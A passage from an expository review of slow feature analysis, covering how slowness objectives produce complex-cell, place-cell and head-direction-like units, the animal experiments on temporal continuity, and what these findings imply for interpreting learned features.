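Berkes and Wiskott chose these movements, so the invariances partly reflect that choice. If the window had only rotated, the same algorithm and photographs would have produced units unlike any cells physiologists have described. The film was also simpler than what animals see. The whole picture moved together, so no object passed in front of another or moved against its background. Shifts are common in real vision, since every eye movement causes one, but their size and how they mix with other changes were assumptions in this simulation.

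In the second control, Berkes and Wiskott replaced the photographs with 36 images of random noise in which the brightness of nearby pixels was correlated as it is in natural photographs. Such images contain no objects, and any edges in them arise by chance. The results were almost identical. In the simulations with shifts, every unit had a modulation ratio below 0.14 except two, whose ratios were about 1.5.

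This weakens one interpretation of the main result, that slowness discovered edges because edges matter in the natural world, since the noise contained no edges. The noise and the photographs shared correlated pixels and a shifting window. A sideways shift changes only the phase of a sine wave, whatever else is in the picture, so pairs of striped filters are a good way to get a steady output from almost any shifting image.

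A third simulation tested whether reducing the data to 100 dimensions had created the stripes. With 10-by-10-pixel windows and no reduction, nearly all of the first 100 units again had Gabor-like patterns and tolerated changes in phase. Two were brightness units, and two others responded to a less clear feature, possibly a diagonal change in brightness.

In the last control, which is the most relevant to interpretability, Berkes and Wiskott undid SFA's ordering by slowness. They mixed the 100 finished units by a rotation, so that each new unit was a weighted sum of all the old ones. The new set still meets SFA's constraints and has the same total slowness. All the mixed units would still have counted as complex cells, with modulation ratios up to 0.37, but some responded to several unrelated orientations and stripe widths, which real complex cells don't do. So ordering the units by slowness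 helped make them easy to describe. Berkes and Wiskott argued that a brain would probably end up with the ordered version anyway, since perfect symmetry between neurons is hard to maintain.

### Other slowness models of V1

Two other models from the same years used related objectives and reproduced different features of V1. Hurri and Hyvärinen (2003) trained linear filters on natural video, rewarding filters whose squared output was similar from one moment to the next. The filters came to resemble simple cells. The objective used the squared output because the output itself isn't slow, since it swings between positive and negative as an edge drifts past the filter.

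Körding and colleagues (2004) trained networks with the structure of the energy model, using gradient descent on a slowness term and a decorrelation term, and obtained classical complex cells. The squaring and adding were already built in, and the networks had no way to subtract, so inhibition couldn't arise. In an earlier study by Kayser, Körding and König (2003), the exponent was learned too, and training for slowness brought it to 2 in most units, which is some evidence that squaring is the right choice.

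Berkes and Wiskott showed how Hurri and Hyvärinen's objective relates to SFA. With the variance fixed, minimising the Δ-value of an output y is the same as maximising ⟨y(t) y(t−1)⟩. If y is a sum of squared filter outputs sₖ², this becomes

Σₖ ⟨sₖ²(t) sₖ²(t−1)⟩ + Σₖ≠ₗ ⟨sₖ²(t) sₗ²(t−1)⟩.

Hurri and Hyvärinen maximised the first sum, which treats each filter separately. The second sum grows when strong activity in one filter tends to follow strong activity in another. A drifting edge produces this pattern in two filters a quarter of a cycle apart, so the second sum can turn a collection of simple cells into a complex cell.

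Hashimoto (2003) applied a gradient-descent version of SFA to quadratic functions of natural video. A few of the resulting units behaved like complex cells, but most had no clear structure. Berkes and Wiskott acknowledged that this contradicts their result. They suggested that Hashimoto's 8-by-8-pixel patches may have been too small for successive frames to have much in common, or that the gradient descent may have stopped at a local minimum.

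### Slowness pulls towards large receptive fields

A neuron's receptive field is the part of the image that affects it. Complex cells in V1 have small receptive fields, while those of Berkes and Wiskott's units usually covered the whole window. Berkes and Wiskott noted that neither SFA nor the statistics of natural images sets an absolute size, so a larger window should give larger patterns.

In *Slowness and Sparseness Have Diverging Effects on Complex Cell Learning*, Lies, Häfner and Bethge (2014) compared slowness with its main alternative, sparseness. In a sparse representation, most units are near zero for any given image and a few respond strongly. Lies and colleagues took patches of 121 pixels, removed the average brightness and trained 60 pairs of filters. Each pair fed an energy unit, which squared the two outputs and added them. They trained the network once for slowness and once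 for sparseness, and kept everything else the same.

When the network was trained for slowness on shifting photographs, its filters became sine waves that ran across the entire patch, in pairs about a quarter of a cycle apart. Together the units computed something close to the Fourier power spectrum, a standard measure of how much of each wave an image contains. When Lies and colleagues made the patches wrap around, so that whatever left on one side re-entered on the other, the network found the Fourier waves almost exactly and its outputs became nearly constant. With ordinary edges, training improved on the Fourier waves only a little, lowering the average speed measure from 0.419 to 0.404 on new data with shifts of up to 3 pixels.

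Training on natural films produced much the same waves as training on artificial shifts. This supports Berkes and Wiskott's decision to rely on shifts, but it also means that slowness alone leads to units unlike those in V1. Training the same network for sparseness produced small, localised edge filters, which look far more like those in V1.

Lies and colleagues explain the difference with an argument that doesn't depend on their particular network. A neuron stops responding when an object moves out of its receptive field. This happens more often when the field is small, so slowness favours large receptive fields. Sparseness favours units that respond rarely, and one way to do that is to respond to only one small place.

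They also trained networks on weighted mixtures of the two objectives. At an intermediate setting, the network achieved more than 80% of the possible gain on both, and its filters looked much like those learned from sparseness alone. So when a model combines the two terms and produces localised edge filters, their shape probably comes mostly from sparseness.

Berkes and Wiskott found that a larger share of their units than of V1 cells responded to only a narrow range of stripe widths, and they suspected that reducing the data to 100 dimensions was the cause. Lies and colleagues argue that the reduction instead hides some of the mismatch. It removes the finest waves first, and those fit the most stripes into a patch. Filters with many stripes respond to a narrow range of widths, so without the reduction the share of narrowly tuned units should be even larger.

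Lies and colleagues also counted how many separate filters a unit's response depends on. The number was small for 130 recorded V1 cells, but averaged about 80 out of a possible 100 for units they trained with SFA. A real complex cell is therefore a simpler function of the image than the slowest quadratic function, and probably less invariant. This difference matters for interpretability because a response that depends on 80 filters is harder to describe in full than one that depends on two.

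Slow units can also be sparse. Berkes and Wiskott measured kurtosis, which is high for signals that are mostly near zero with occasional large peaks. It averaged 12.9 for their units and 0.4 for the input, although SFA does not reward sparse outputs. The units were often quiet because the stripes they responded to were absent, and hardly ever because those stripes were in the wrong place.

### What an edge filter says about its origin

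Edge filters also appear in networks with no slowness objective. In 1996 Olshausen and Field trained a network to reconstruct still photographs from as few active units as possible. Its filters had the flanking light and dark stripes of simple cells, as Matteucci, Piasini and Zoccolan recount in *Unsupervised learning of mid-level visual representations* (2024). Supervised networks have edge filters too. AlexNet, the image classifier that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 2012, has striped, oriented filters in its first layer, alongside others that respond to blobs of colour. Its training photographs came in no meaningful order, so temporal slowness can't have shaped these filters.

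This limits what we can infer from a V1-like unit. Suppose someone finds edge filters in a network or a brain and wants to know whether slowness or sparseness produced them. By Bayes' rule, the finding multiplies the odds by

P(edge filters | slowness) / P(edge filters | sparseness).

If both objectives produce edge filters nearly every time, this ratio is close to 1 and the finding barely changes the odds. Edge filters are easy to recognise, but because so many objectives produce them, they are likewise weak evidence that slowness is especially good at producing readable units.

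Tolerance to phase is somewhat better evidence. Lies and colleagues' sparse network also had phase-tolerant units, but only because its designers had wired the filters in pairs. Hashimoto searched general quadratic functions for statistically independent outputs, an objective closely related to sparseness, and got squared simple cells rather than complex cells. Berkes and Wiskott searched the same kind of functions for slow outputs and got complex cells. Hashimoto's own slowness experiment did not agree with theirs, however, which weakens the comparison.

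Even a close resemblance to V1 can't establish how V1 develops. Testing that requires changing what an animal sees over time and checking whether its neurons change as the theory predicts.

### Swapping objects in front of monkeys

Li and DiCarlo (2008) did this with monkeys in *Unsupervised natural experience rapidly alters invariant object representation in visual cortex*. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later visual area whose neurons can respond more strongly to one object than to another across changes in position and size. When a monkey looks towards an object at the side of its view, the object's image jumps to the centre of the retina. The images before and after the eye movement nearly always show the same object, and Földiák's trace rule relies on this regularity.

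Li and DiCarlo broke this rule by swapping one object for another while the monkey's eyes were moving, so that object A at the side of the visual field was regularly followed by object B at the centre. If neurons learn from which images follow each other, a neuron that prefers A to B should gradually lose this preference at the position where the swaps occur. The neurons did lose it, and in some cases the preference reversed. The change grew with exposure and was significant in single neurons after one hour.

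*Unsupervised Natural Visual Experience Rapidly Reshapes Size-Invariant Object Representation in Inferior Temporal* (Li and DiCarlo, 2010) extended the result from position to size. According to Matteucci and colleagues' review, the effect was the same whether the object changed abruptly or morphed smoothly into another while growing or shrinking. The effect developed over a few hours. It didn't depend on the size or timing of the monkeys' rewards, so it is hard to explain as learning from reward.

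People make similar mistakes. After Wallis and colleagues showed volunteers a face that slowly turned into another face as the head rotated, the volunteers tended to confuse the two. But the order of the images may matter less than a strict slowness account suggests. In other experiments that the review describes, seeing an object from different angles in random order improved recognition, as long as the views came close together in time.

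The monkey experiments show that experience can reshape existing tolerance, but not that the tolerance first arose this way, since the animals had already spent years looking at ordinary objects. They also concern IT, several stages beyond V1. Crijns, Kaliukhovich and colleagues (2019) tried a comparable swap on V1 without success in *Unsupervised Temporal Contiguity Experience Does Not Break the Invariance of Orientation Selectivity*. They repeatedly showed eight rats a grating whose stripe width and orientation changed together. The neurons responded to the change of orientation, but their orientation preferences stayed the same across stripe widths. Matteucci and colleagues suspect that V1 becomes rigid in adulthood while IT stays flexible. If they are right, experiments on V1 should look for an effect early in life.

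### Raising rats on scrambled film

In *Unsupervised experience with temporal continuity of the visual environment is causally involved* (2020), Matteucci and Zoccolan raised 18 rats in darkness except for four hours a day, which the rats spent in transparent cages surrounded by screens. This lasted from 14 days after birth, around when rats open their eyes, until day 60. Eight rats saw natural films, and the other ten saw the same kind of film with its frames in random order.

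Scrambling leaves each frame intact, so both groups saw the same edges, textures and shapes, but it removes the temporal continuity that a slowness objective relies on. If successive frames are unrelated, every function of the image has a Δ-value of 2, the same as white noise, so the objective can't favor a complex cell over a unit with random weights.

The rats raised on scrambled film had markedly fewer complex cells in V1, and those cells worked less well. Their V1 was also worse at signalling an edge's orientation when the edge's position varied. Matteucci and Zoccolan emphasise that simple cells developed normally, and orientation tuning was equally sharp in both groups. These results are the best evidence so far that V1 uses the continuity of visual experience to build invariance.

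The rat result is also evidence against models that rely purely on slowness. Körding and colleagues' networks learn both their edge filters and the pairing of those filters from the same slowness signal, and so does SFA when it starts from pixels. Trained on scrambled film, they should lose both, but the rats kept their edge filters and lost only part of the pairing. Berkes, Turner and Sahani (2009) had anticipated this outcome in *A Structured Model of Video Reproduces Primary Visual Cortical Organisation*. Their model's objective favours independence between variables as well as stability over time, and it still learned filters like simple cells from shuffled frames, though less tidy ones. They pointed to cats raised under a strobe light flashing eight times a second, whose simple cells had wider receptive fields that otherwise kept their spatial structure. The simplest reading of the cat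 and rat results together is that something like sparse coding gives V1 its edge filters, and temporal continuity helps combine them into units that tolerate shifts.

The rats shown scrambled film still had some complex cells, which continuity on the screens can't explain. These cells may come from waves of spontaneous firing that sweep across the retina before the eyes open. *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells* reports that SFA also produces complex cells from simulated retinal waves, and predicts that some animals have complex cells at or soon after birth. If so, slowness could be responsible for these cells as well. But they could equally come from genes, or from a learning rule that doesn't depend on time.

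Besides reducing slowness, scrambling makes the film flicker far more, which could affect the development of the cortex in other ways, and makes the next frame impossible to predict. A rule that rewards predictable outputs would therefore fail on the scrambled film just as a slowness rule does. To distinguish the two rules, an experimenter would need a film that changes quickly but regularly, such as a short set of very different pictures repeating in a fixed order. A rat could learn to predict that film, even though very little in it would change slowly.

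## Units that respond to place, direction and view

Complex cells keep responding when an edge shifts slightly. Some neurons in and around the hippocampus, a part of the brain that supports memory and navigation, tolerate much larger changes in the image. They respond to where an animal is or which way it faces, even though the image on its retina is rarely the same twice. Models of these cells are a good test of whether slowness gives interpretable units, because position and heading are easy to name and an experimenter can measure both exactly.

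O'Keefe and Dostrovsky found place cells, the best known of these units, in the rat hippocampus in 1971. A place cell fires when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. In an open arena, most place cells fire whichever way the rat is facing, but on a narrow track most fire only when the rat is moving in one direction. A head-direction cell fires when the head points a particular way, wherever the animal is, and typically responds over a range of 60 to 150 degrees. Spatial-view cells, found in monkeys, fire when the animal looks at a particular part of the room from any position.

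In 2005, researchers discovered grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies input to the hippocampus. Each grid cell has many firing fields that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. The activity of one grid cell is therefore not enough to locate the rat, but the combined activity of a group with different spacings is.

### A rat that can only see

An animal can work out its position by looking around or by path integration, which means adding up its own steps and turns. Path integration works in the dark, but its errors accumulate until a landmark corrects them. Franzius and colleagues' model has no memory, so it cannot path integrate. They offered it as a test of how much vision alone can explain about these cells, not as a complete account of them.

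Their virtual rat wandered at random through a rectangular room with textured walls, with some momentum to smooth its path. Its view was 320 degrees wide and 40 degrees high. The network processed each frame, 38,400 numbers governed by three variables, in four steps:

1. A grid of 7 by 63 SFA nodes covered the image, each receiving an overlapping patch of 10 by 10 colour pixels.
2. A second layer of 2 by 15 nodes combined the outputs of neighbouring first-layer nodes.
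3. A single SFA node combined everything from the second layer. Its outputs are the network's slow outputs.
4. A final node formed weighted sums of the slow outputs, chosen to be sparse.

Each SFA node reduced the dimensionality of its input with linear SFA, computed squares and products of the resulting components, added a little noise and ran linear SFA again. Franzius and colleagues trained the layers in order from the bottom up, on 100,000 frames each. They trained the two lowest layers once and then kept them fixed, reasoning that an adult's visual system is fairly stable. They retrained only the top layer for each new room or style of movement.

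### Why the slowest functions are waves

The top SFA node computes a complicated polynomial in thousands of pixel values, so an exact theory of its output looks out of reach. Franzius and colleagues got around this by removing the pixels from the problem. If the room is varied enough, every combination of position and heading produces a different picture. Any function of the picture is then also a function of the rat's configuration s = (x, y, φ), where x and y are its coordinates and φ is its heading. Writing v for the rate at which the configuration changes, the chain rule gives

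ẏ = ∇g(s) · v, and so Δ(g) = ⟨(∇g(s) · v)²⟩.

An output changes quickly when the rat moves fast through a region where the function g is steep. The best functions are therefore flat where the rat moves fast and steeper where it moves slowly.

Suppose the network could compute any smooth function of the configuration. Minimising the Δ-value then leads to an eigenvalue problem, the continuous counterpart of the one that SFA solves with matrices:

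−(1/p) ∇ · (p K ∇g) = Δ g

Here p is how often the rat visits each configuration, and K is a matrix that describes how fast and in which directions it typically moves from there. At a wall, the slope of g towards the wall must be zero. The solutions with the smallest eigenvalues are the slowest functions. Equations of this type also describe standing waves on a drumhead.

For a rectangular room with sides Lₓ and Lᵧ, the solutions are simple if the rat visits all positions and headings equally often and turns its head independently of its walking. Apart from a scale factor, they are

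g = cos(lπx/Lₓ) · cos(mπy/Lᵧ) · cos(kφ),

or the same with sin(kφ) in place of cos(kφ). The whole numbers l and m count the half-waves along each side of the room, and k counts the full cycles that the output goes through as the head turns once. With l = 1 and the other two at zero, the output is highest at one wall and lowest at the opposite one. The Δ-value of each solution is

Δ = π²⟨v²⟩ (l²/Lₓ² + m²/Lᵧ²) + ⟨ω²⟩k².

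In this formula, ⟨v²⟩ is the mean squared walking speed along either axis and ⟨ω²⟩ is the mean squared turning speed in radians. The part with l and m is the penalty for depending on position, which rises with walking speed and with the number of ripples across the floor. The last term is the penalty for depending on heading. l, m and the matching number for heading can't all be zero, because that would give the constant solution.

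The simulated network's outputs closely matched these waves, apart from flipped signs, mirror images and some mixing between solutions that were almost equally slow. This is a stronger result than a resemblance to brain cells, because the theory predicts the form of each output from the room and the rat's movements. It also shows that the network could extract position and heading from pixels, which the theory only assumes.

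According to the same theory, the waves are closer together where the rat moves more slowly, for example near walls, so the slow outputs have finer spatial resolution there. Franzius and colleagues suggest that this may explain why recorded place fields tend to be smaller near the edges of an arena.

### Movement decides what the outputs encode

Whether position or heading comes out first depends on a single ratio, the relative rotational speed. It divides turning speed, in full circles per second, by walking speed, in room lengths per second. If r is this ratio, the Δ-value is proportional to

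l² + (Lₓ²/Lᵧ²)m² + 4r²k².

Franzius and colleagues first set r to 32, so the simulated rat turned its head quickly while walking slowly. The slowest function that depends on heading then varies as fast as a pattern with 64 half-waves along one wall (4 × 32² = 64² = 4,096). In a room with sides in the ratio 3 to 2, more than 2,000 functions of position alone vary more slowly than this. None of the 32 slowest outputs in the simulation depended on heading.

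They then set r to 0.08, for a rat that walks fast and rarely turns. Dependence on heading now adds only 0.0256k² to the slowness objective, and in theory the eight slowest functions encode heading alone. The simulation results matched the theory, with the two slowest outputs following the sine and cosine of the heading. Both runs used the same room, pictures and learning rule.

These two settings are extreme, and a real rat needs both kinds of cell at once. For a more realistic test, Franzius and colleagues kept the head within 90 degrees of the direction of travel and set r to 0.6. They trained two groups of units on the same walk. One learned at a constant rate and became place-like. The other learned less when the head turned quickly, and became sensitive to head direction. An animal could control its learning this way using signals from the balance organs of the inner ear.

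In a third kind of movement, the rat kept its gaze on a point on the wall while it walked. The point drifted slowly, but the rat's position and heading both varied quickly. The theory also applies with the fixated point in place of the heading, and the network learned to encode where the rat was looking. One of the final units was active only when the rat looked at the bottom left corner of the room, from any position. When Franzius and colleagues plotted such units against compass heading, the pattern was obscure, with diagonal stripes in some of the slow outputs. The pattern became clear only when they plotted the units against the fixated point, so someone who didn't know how this rat moved could easily have called the units uninterpretable.

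The model recovers whatever is visible and varies slowly, and it recovered position and heading because the simulation contained little else that varied slowly. The virtual room was completely static, but Franzius and colleagues note that in a natural setting the direction of sunlight might become the slowest feature. When the rat lived in several rooms and seldom moved between them, some outputs encoded which room it was in.

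### From waves to places

None of the slow outputs is a place cell, because each one varies as a wave across the whole room. In the run with fast turning, place-like units appeared only when Franzius and colleagues passed the 16 slowest outputs to the final sparse-coding node.

That node used independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for weighted sums of its inputs that are as statistically independent as possible and, with inputs like these, gives sparse outputs. Most of the resulting units had a single peak, each at a different position, and were unaffected by heading, like their inputs. The less sparse units had larger fields or more than one peak. Other sparse methods gave similar results, including competitive learning, which is more biologically plausible. Applying ICA to the eight slowest outputs of the run with slow turning gave units that each responded most strongly to one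 direction, like head-direction cells.

The number of slow outputs the experimenter chooses to pass on affects how easily a person can name the final units. In the more realistic simulation, doubling this number brought in faster outputs that depended on both position and heading, and many of the final units then mixed the two.

In 2006, Wyss, König and Verschure reported place-like units from an objective based on temporal stability, without an explicit step to make responses sparse. Franzius and colleagues call this "somewhat surprising", because stability alone doesn't favour localised responses. The 2006 model also used a local memory, so its results are hard to compare directly with those of Franzius and colleagues.

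On a long narrow track, where the virtual rat turned round mostly at the ends, six of the ten final units each fired at a single position, and only when the rat faced one way. Real place cells on tracks behave similarly. In the model, this direction dependence results from how the rat moves, so an animal that often turned round in mid-track should have fewer direction-dependent place cells. Franzius and colleagues found little data to test this prediction. They mention one possible counterexample, a plus-shaped maze in which place cells at the centre depended on direction even though rats turn more often there than in the arms.

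The match with grid cells is weaker. Like grid cells, the slow outputs respond at regularly repeating locations across the floor, but in a rectangular room these locations form a rectangular pattern rather than a hexagonal one. Their spacing also depends on the size of the room, while recorded grid cells had spacings of 39 to 73 centimetres. Franzius and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the constraint that outputs be uncorrelated over the entire training period, and report preliminary signs that decorrelating them over a shorter time window can produce hexagonal patterns.

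The results held when the images had only a few hundred pixels and when the view was narrowed to 60 degrees. With the full 320-degree view, even a network restricted to weighted sums of pixels found seven of the eight expected head-direction functions, though it did worse on position. Most of the slow outputs for heading therefore didn't require the deep hierarchy in that setting. *Bio-inspired visual self-localization in real world scenarios using Slow Feature Analysis* (Metka, Franzius and Bauer-Wersing, 2018) later reported that slow outputs learned from real camera images also encoded the camera's position but not its orientation.

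### Replaying six rat experiments

A unit that fires in one corner of a room may be responding to the corner or to the view from there. To tell which, an experimenter has to change the room. In *Modeling place field activity with hierarchical slow feature analysis*, Schönfeld and Wiskott (2015) did this by simulating six published rat experiments with a similar network of 32 final units.

In one experiment by Schönfeld and Wiskott, the only landmark in a round arena was a white card on the wall. When they moved the card a quarter of the way round after training, the place fields moved with it, as they do in rats. In another experiment, a square box had three cards of different sizes. Removing a card usually weakened nearby fields more than distant ones, which also agrees with the recordings. The original experimenters took this as evidence that place cells encode distances to landmarks. Schönfeld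 and Wiskott have a simpler explanation: a nearby card fills more of the rat's view, so removing it changes the picture more. Consistent with this, units next to a missing card were less affected when the rat faced away from it.

Removing two cards at once made some units that had fired in one corner fire in several. "Top left corner" was a good name for such a unit in the training room, but the unit was responding to a view that happened to occur only in that corner. This is the same mislabelling problem as with the bookshelf on the north wall, and here it affected units that a person would have named with confidence.

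In the narrow-track experiment, 11 of the 32 simulated units were mostly silent, 9 clearly preferred one direction of travel and 12 fired in both. In the original recordings, the experimenters classed 14 of 25 cells as highly directional, 6 as relatively non-directional and 5 as ambiguous, so the model had a smaller share of directional units. When the rat followed a diamond-shaped path through an open arena, 16 of the 32 units had a clear field in one direction and almost none in the other. This supports the idea that the path, rather than the shape of the arena, makes place cells directional.

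In another experiment, the arena changed in stages from a square to a circle, both of which the virtual rat knew. The place fields changed gradually from one stage to the next. Two laboratories had done this experiment with real rats, and one found a gradual change while the other found a sudden one, so either result from the model would have matched one of them. When the box was stretched, most place fields stayed at particular walls or corners, kept their relative position or split in two. Rats' place cells do some of the same things.

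Schönfeld and Wiskott ran each simulation once, and for their side-by-side comparisons they chose the units that looked most like the published recordings. With 32 units to choose from, a good match to one or two cells isn't very surprising. The population counts and the responses to moved landmarks are better evidence. The model needs light, whereas real place cells keep firing for several minutes in darkness.

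### Slow features as input for a navigating agent

Place-like units might also be useful to an artificial agent. *Interpretable Brain-Inspired Representations Improve RL Performance on Visual Navigation Tasks* (Lange, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated agents that had to find a red cube in a maze. Each agent saw a small colour picture and could turn 15 degrees left or right or step forward. It learned from reward using proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method.

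One group of agents received 32 slow features instead of pixels. Lange and colleagues had trained the SFA hierarchy beforehand on 80,000 frames from a random walk through each empty maze, and they added no sparse step. Other agents used the 32 largest principal components of the same frames (PCA), or one of two convolutional networks that learned together with the agent. NatureCNN is a common default for such tasks, and CustomCNN copied the layout of the SFA hierarchy. The scores are the average number of steps to the end of an episode, so lower is better:

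| Input to the agent | Star maze, fixed target | Star maze, random target | Two similar rooms | Four coloured rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow features | 69 | 147 | 277 | 232 |
| NatureCNN | 415 | 309 | 266 | 187 |
| CustomCNN | 652 | 364 | 300 | 237 |
| PCA | 773 | 1,005 | 179 | 222 |
| Random movement | 1,134 | 1,073 | 300 | 231 |
| Best route (human trials) | 36 | 16 | 76 | 53 |

In the star maze with a fixed target, the agents with slow features did far better than all the others. They turned towards the correct arm at once, even when the cube was out of sight, so they evidently had information about which way they were facing. They did badly in the other two environments. In the one with two nearly identical rooms, the slow features had the same values in both rooms. In the four coloured rooms, these agents did no better than random movement and ignored the cube even when it was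 in view. Lange and colleagues had trained the features without a cube in the maze, so training did little to make the features encode it.

They credit the success in the star maze to slowness rather than the network's layout, because CustomCNN had the same layout and did worse. That comparison isn't quite fair, because CustomCNN had to learn visual features from rewards alone, while the SFA network was first trained on 80,000 frames. PCA was fitted to the same frames but could produce only weighted sums of pixels. A better control would train the same layout on the same frames with another unsupervised objective.

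"Interpretable" in the title mostly refers to what an observer can decode from all 32 features together. A linear regression recovered the agent's heading from them to within a few degrees, but it did about as well on the PCA features and failed on the NatureCNN features. A few slow features were also readable individually. One had a different, nearly constant value in each of the four coloured rooms, and another was strongly positive only in the centre of the star maze. Being able to read the features doesn't explain the agent's decisions, because an ordinary neural network still turned them into actions.

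### Place-like units in networks that never learned about space

*The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, by Luo, Mok and Love, bears on how surprising place-like units are. They looked for such units in networks trained to recognise objects in photographs. They took pictures of a virtual laboratory from 289 positions, with 24 headings at each, and passed them through several standard networks. Linear regression on the networks' internal activity could estimate position, heading and distance to the nearest wall, even when the networks were untrained and had random weights.

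Many individual units also met published criteria for place cells, head-direction cells or border cells, which fire along the edges of an arena. When Luo, Mok and Love removed the highest-scoring units and repeated the decoding, the estimates hardly got worse, and removing the same number of units at random had a similar effect. They conclude that such cell types arise in any sufficiently complex system and have no special role in representing space.

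In the reviews published with the paper, the reviewers accept the warning but dispute the conclusion. One reviewer points out that few of the place-like units were independent of heading, whereas many hippocampal place cells are, and that the examples shown were much more weakly tuned than real cells. The head-direction units also varied with position, as though responding to particular objects in view. Another reviewer notes that real place and head-direction cells keep working in the dark, which no purely visual network could explain. The reviewers also argue that decoding position from many weakly tuned units is unsurprising, and that a fair test of a cell type's role would be to have the network navigate and then to remove those cells.

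Luo, Mok and Love reply that they meant their networks as a null model, not as models of the brain. This baseline shows what someone could find without any spatial learning, and they argue that claims about special cell types should require evidence beyond it. They planned further experiments with blurred images and different rooms.

A unit that fires mostly in one part of a room isn't much evidence of a slowness objective if a network with random weights can contain one. Independence from heading is better evidence. When the virtual rat turned quickly, all of the place-like units in its network were independent of heading, and changing only the rat's movements made units independent of position instead. Changing the movements couldn't have this effect on a network with fixed random weights, because the order of the frames doesn't affect it. To measure how much slowness adds, one could pass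 the virtual rat's pictures through an untrained network, apply the same sparse step, and compare how strongly the resulting units and the trained network's units vary with heading.

### Grid cells that depend on the target

A similar dispute concerns grid cells. Several groups trained recurrent networks to path integrate and found units that resembled grid cells. These networks carry information from one time step to the next. The findings suggested that grid cells are a natural solution to the task. *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) tested that idea by training more than 11,000 such networks with different architectures, settings and outputs. Most learned to track position in a 2.2-metre arena to within 10 centimetres, but few had any grid-like units, even though one unit with a high enough score was sufficient for a network to count as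 having them.

What mattered most was the form in which the network had to report its position. Networks that reported coordinates had no grid cells, nor did networks whose outputs were simple bumps of activity, each centred on one place. Grids appeared when the target for each output was a narrow bump minus a wider one:

f(d) = a exp(−d²/2σ²) − b exp(−d²/2τ²),

where d is the distance from the output's preferred place, a and b are the heights of the two bumps, and σ and τ are their widths, with τ larger than σ. Even then, only particular versions worked reliably. Published papers had described a version with equal heights, but their code normalised each bump across all the outputs. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the version in the papers, no grids formed.

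Subtracting the wide bump removes the coarsest spatial waves from the target, and the narrow bump contains hardly any fine ones. This leaves a band of intermediate wavelengths, so the target already favours a certain spacing. Consistent with this, Schaeffer and colleagues found that grid spacing increased with bump width. The networks also developed only one spacing at a time, while the brain has several, each typically about 1.4 times the next smaller one.

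Sorscher, Mel and colleagues defend the original result. Their paper *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* uses the mathematics of pattern formation to explain why networks whose units cannot have negative activity develop hexagonal lattices. They answered the criticism in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, which uses that theory to assess the new simulations. Both sides agree that path integration alone is not enough to produce grids, but they disagree about whether the extra conditions are reasonable assumptions about the brain or build the result into the model.

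In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) repeated that trained path integrators almost never learn grids unless researchers insert them by other means. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) concludes that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks. By contrast, Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, reported grid-like behaviour in networks trained on non-spatial tasks, which makes a grid-like unit poor evidence of path integration in any case.

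The review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) is more favourable to path integration as part of the explanation. In the models it compares, requiring an efficient code for position is enough to produce hexagonal grids, and path integration aligns their axes as in the brain. Several grid spacings appear only when the model combines path integration with a nonlinear objective for encoding position. No trained model has yet reproduced the mechanism by which the brain is thought to update its grids during movement.

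The slowness model also involves design choices, such as how many slow outputs to keep and whether to include a sparse step, without which it has no place-like units. But its training target contains no map of the room or position labels. The theory explains why the network learns to represent position anyway. In a static room with a quickly turning head, position changes more slowly than anything else that affects the view.

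## Why slow features need not be readable one at a time

The virtual rat's network recovered position from pixels, so the second premise held in that room. The third premise adds that it should do so in units a person can read. The formula that predicts the network's outputs also shows how this can fail, as two simple rooms illustrate. In both, the camera visits every spot equally often, moves equally fast in both directions and turns so quickly that the slowest outputs do not depend on heading. Let x and y be the camera's distances along two adjoining walls.

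### A tie in a square room

In a square room with sides of length L, the slowest function of x is cos(πx/L) and the slowest function of y is cos(πy/L). They have the same Δ-value. Scale both to unit variance, call them c and d, and rotate the pair by any angle θ:

u = c cos θ + d sin θ

w = d cos θ − c sin θ

Because the original two features are equally slow, the new pair is as good a solution for SFA as the old one. At 45 degrees, u is highest in one corner, lowest in the opposite corner and zero along the diagonal between the other two. Half of its variance comes from x and half from y, and it could loosely be called "closeness to the south-west corner". At 20 degrees, 88% of the variance comes from x and 12% from y, and no short name fits.

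A linear probe can recover c equally well at every angle θ, because c = u cos θ − w sin θ. The layer as a whole is therefore equally readable whichever pair SFA returns, but its single units can be harder to read.

Real rooms are rarely exactly square, but a near tie causes the same trouble when data are limited. Sprekeler, Zito and Wiskott (2014), in *An Extension of Slow Feature Analysis for Nonlinear Blind Source Separation*, estimated how much data it takes to separate two signals whose Δ-values differ by a small amount δ. They cut the recording into N stretches, each about as long as the signal takes to change appreciably, and found that the smallest difference SFA can resolve is roughly

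δ/Δ ≈ 1/√N.

If one wall is 1% longer than the other, the Δ-values differ by 2%, so N has to be about 2,500. If the carrier takes six seconds to cross the room, each stretch lasts about two seconds, so the film has to run for well over an hour. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. With less film, chance correlations determine the angle.

The sine and cosine of the heading are equally slow in any room, so the direction in which a heading unit peaks is arbitrary, and Franzius and colleagues had to adjust this angle by hand before comparing theory with simulation. The arbitrary angle does little harm, since compass directions have no natural starting point. For their narrow track, the theory predicted that all functions would come in equally slow pairs. Only the rat's occasional turns in mid-track broke these ties in the simulation, by making the functions that depend on direction a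 little faster.

### Copies in a long room

Now make the room three times as long as it is wide, with x running along the long side. The Δ-values, relative to the slowest function of y, are:

| Half-waves along the long side | Half-waves along the short side | Relative Δ-value | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/9 | x |
| 2 | 0 | 4/9 | x |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | x |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | y |
| 1 | 1 | 10/9 | x and y |
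| 2 | 1 | 13/9 | x and y |

The two slowest outputs both encode x. The second is uncorrelated with the first but redundant, because cos(2πx/L) = 2cos²(πx/L) − 1. It is also harder to read, because it is high at both ends of the room and low in the middle. A researcher who kept only these two outputs because position has two coordinates would learn nothing about y. The first function of y is as slow as the third wave along x, so the third and fourth outputs may mix the two.

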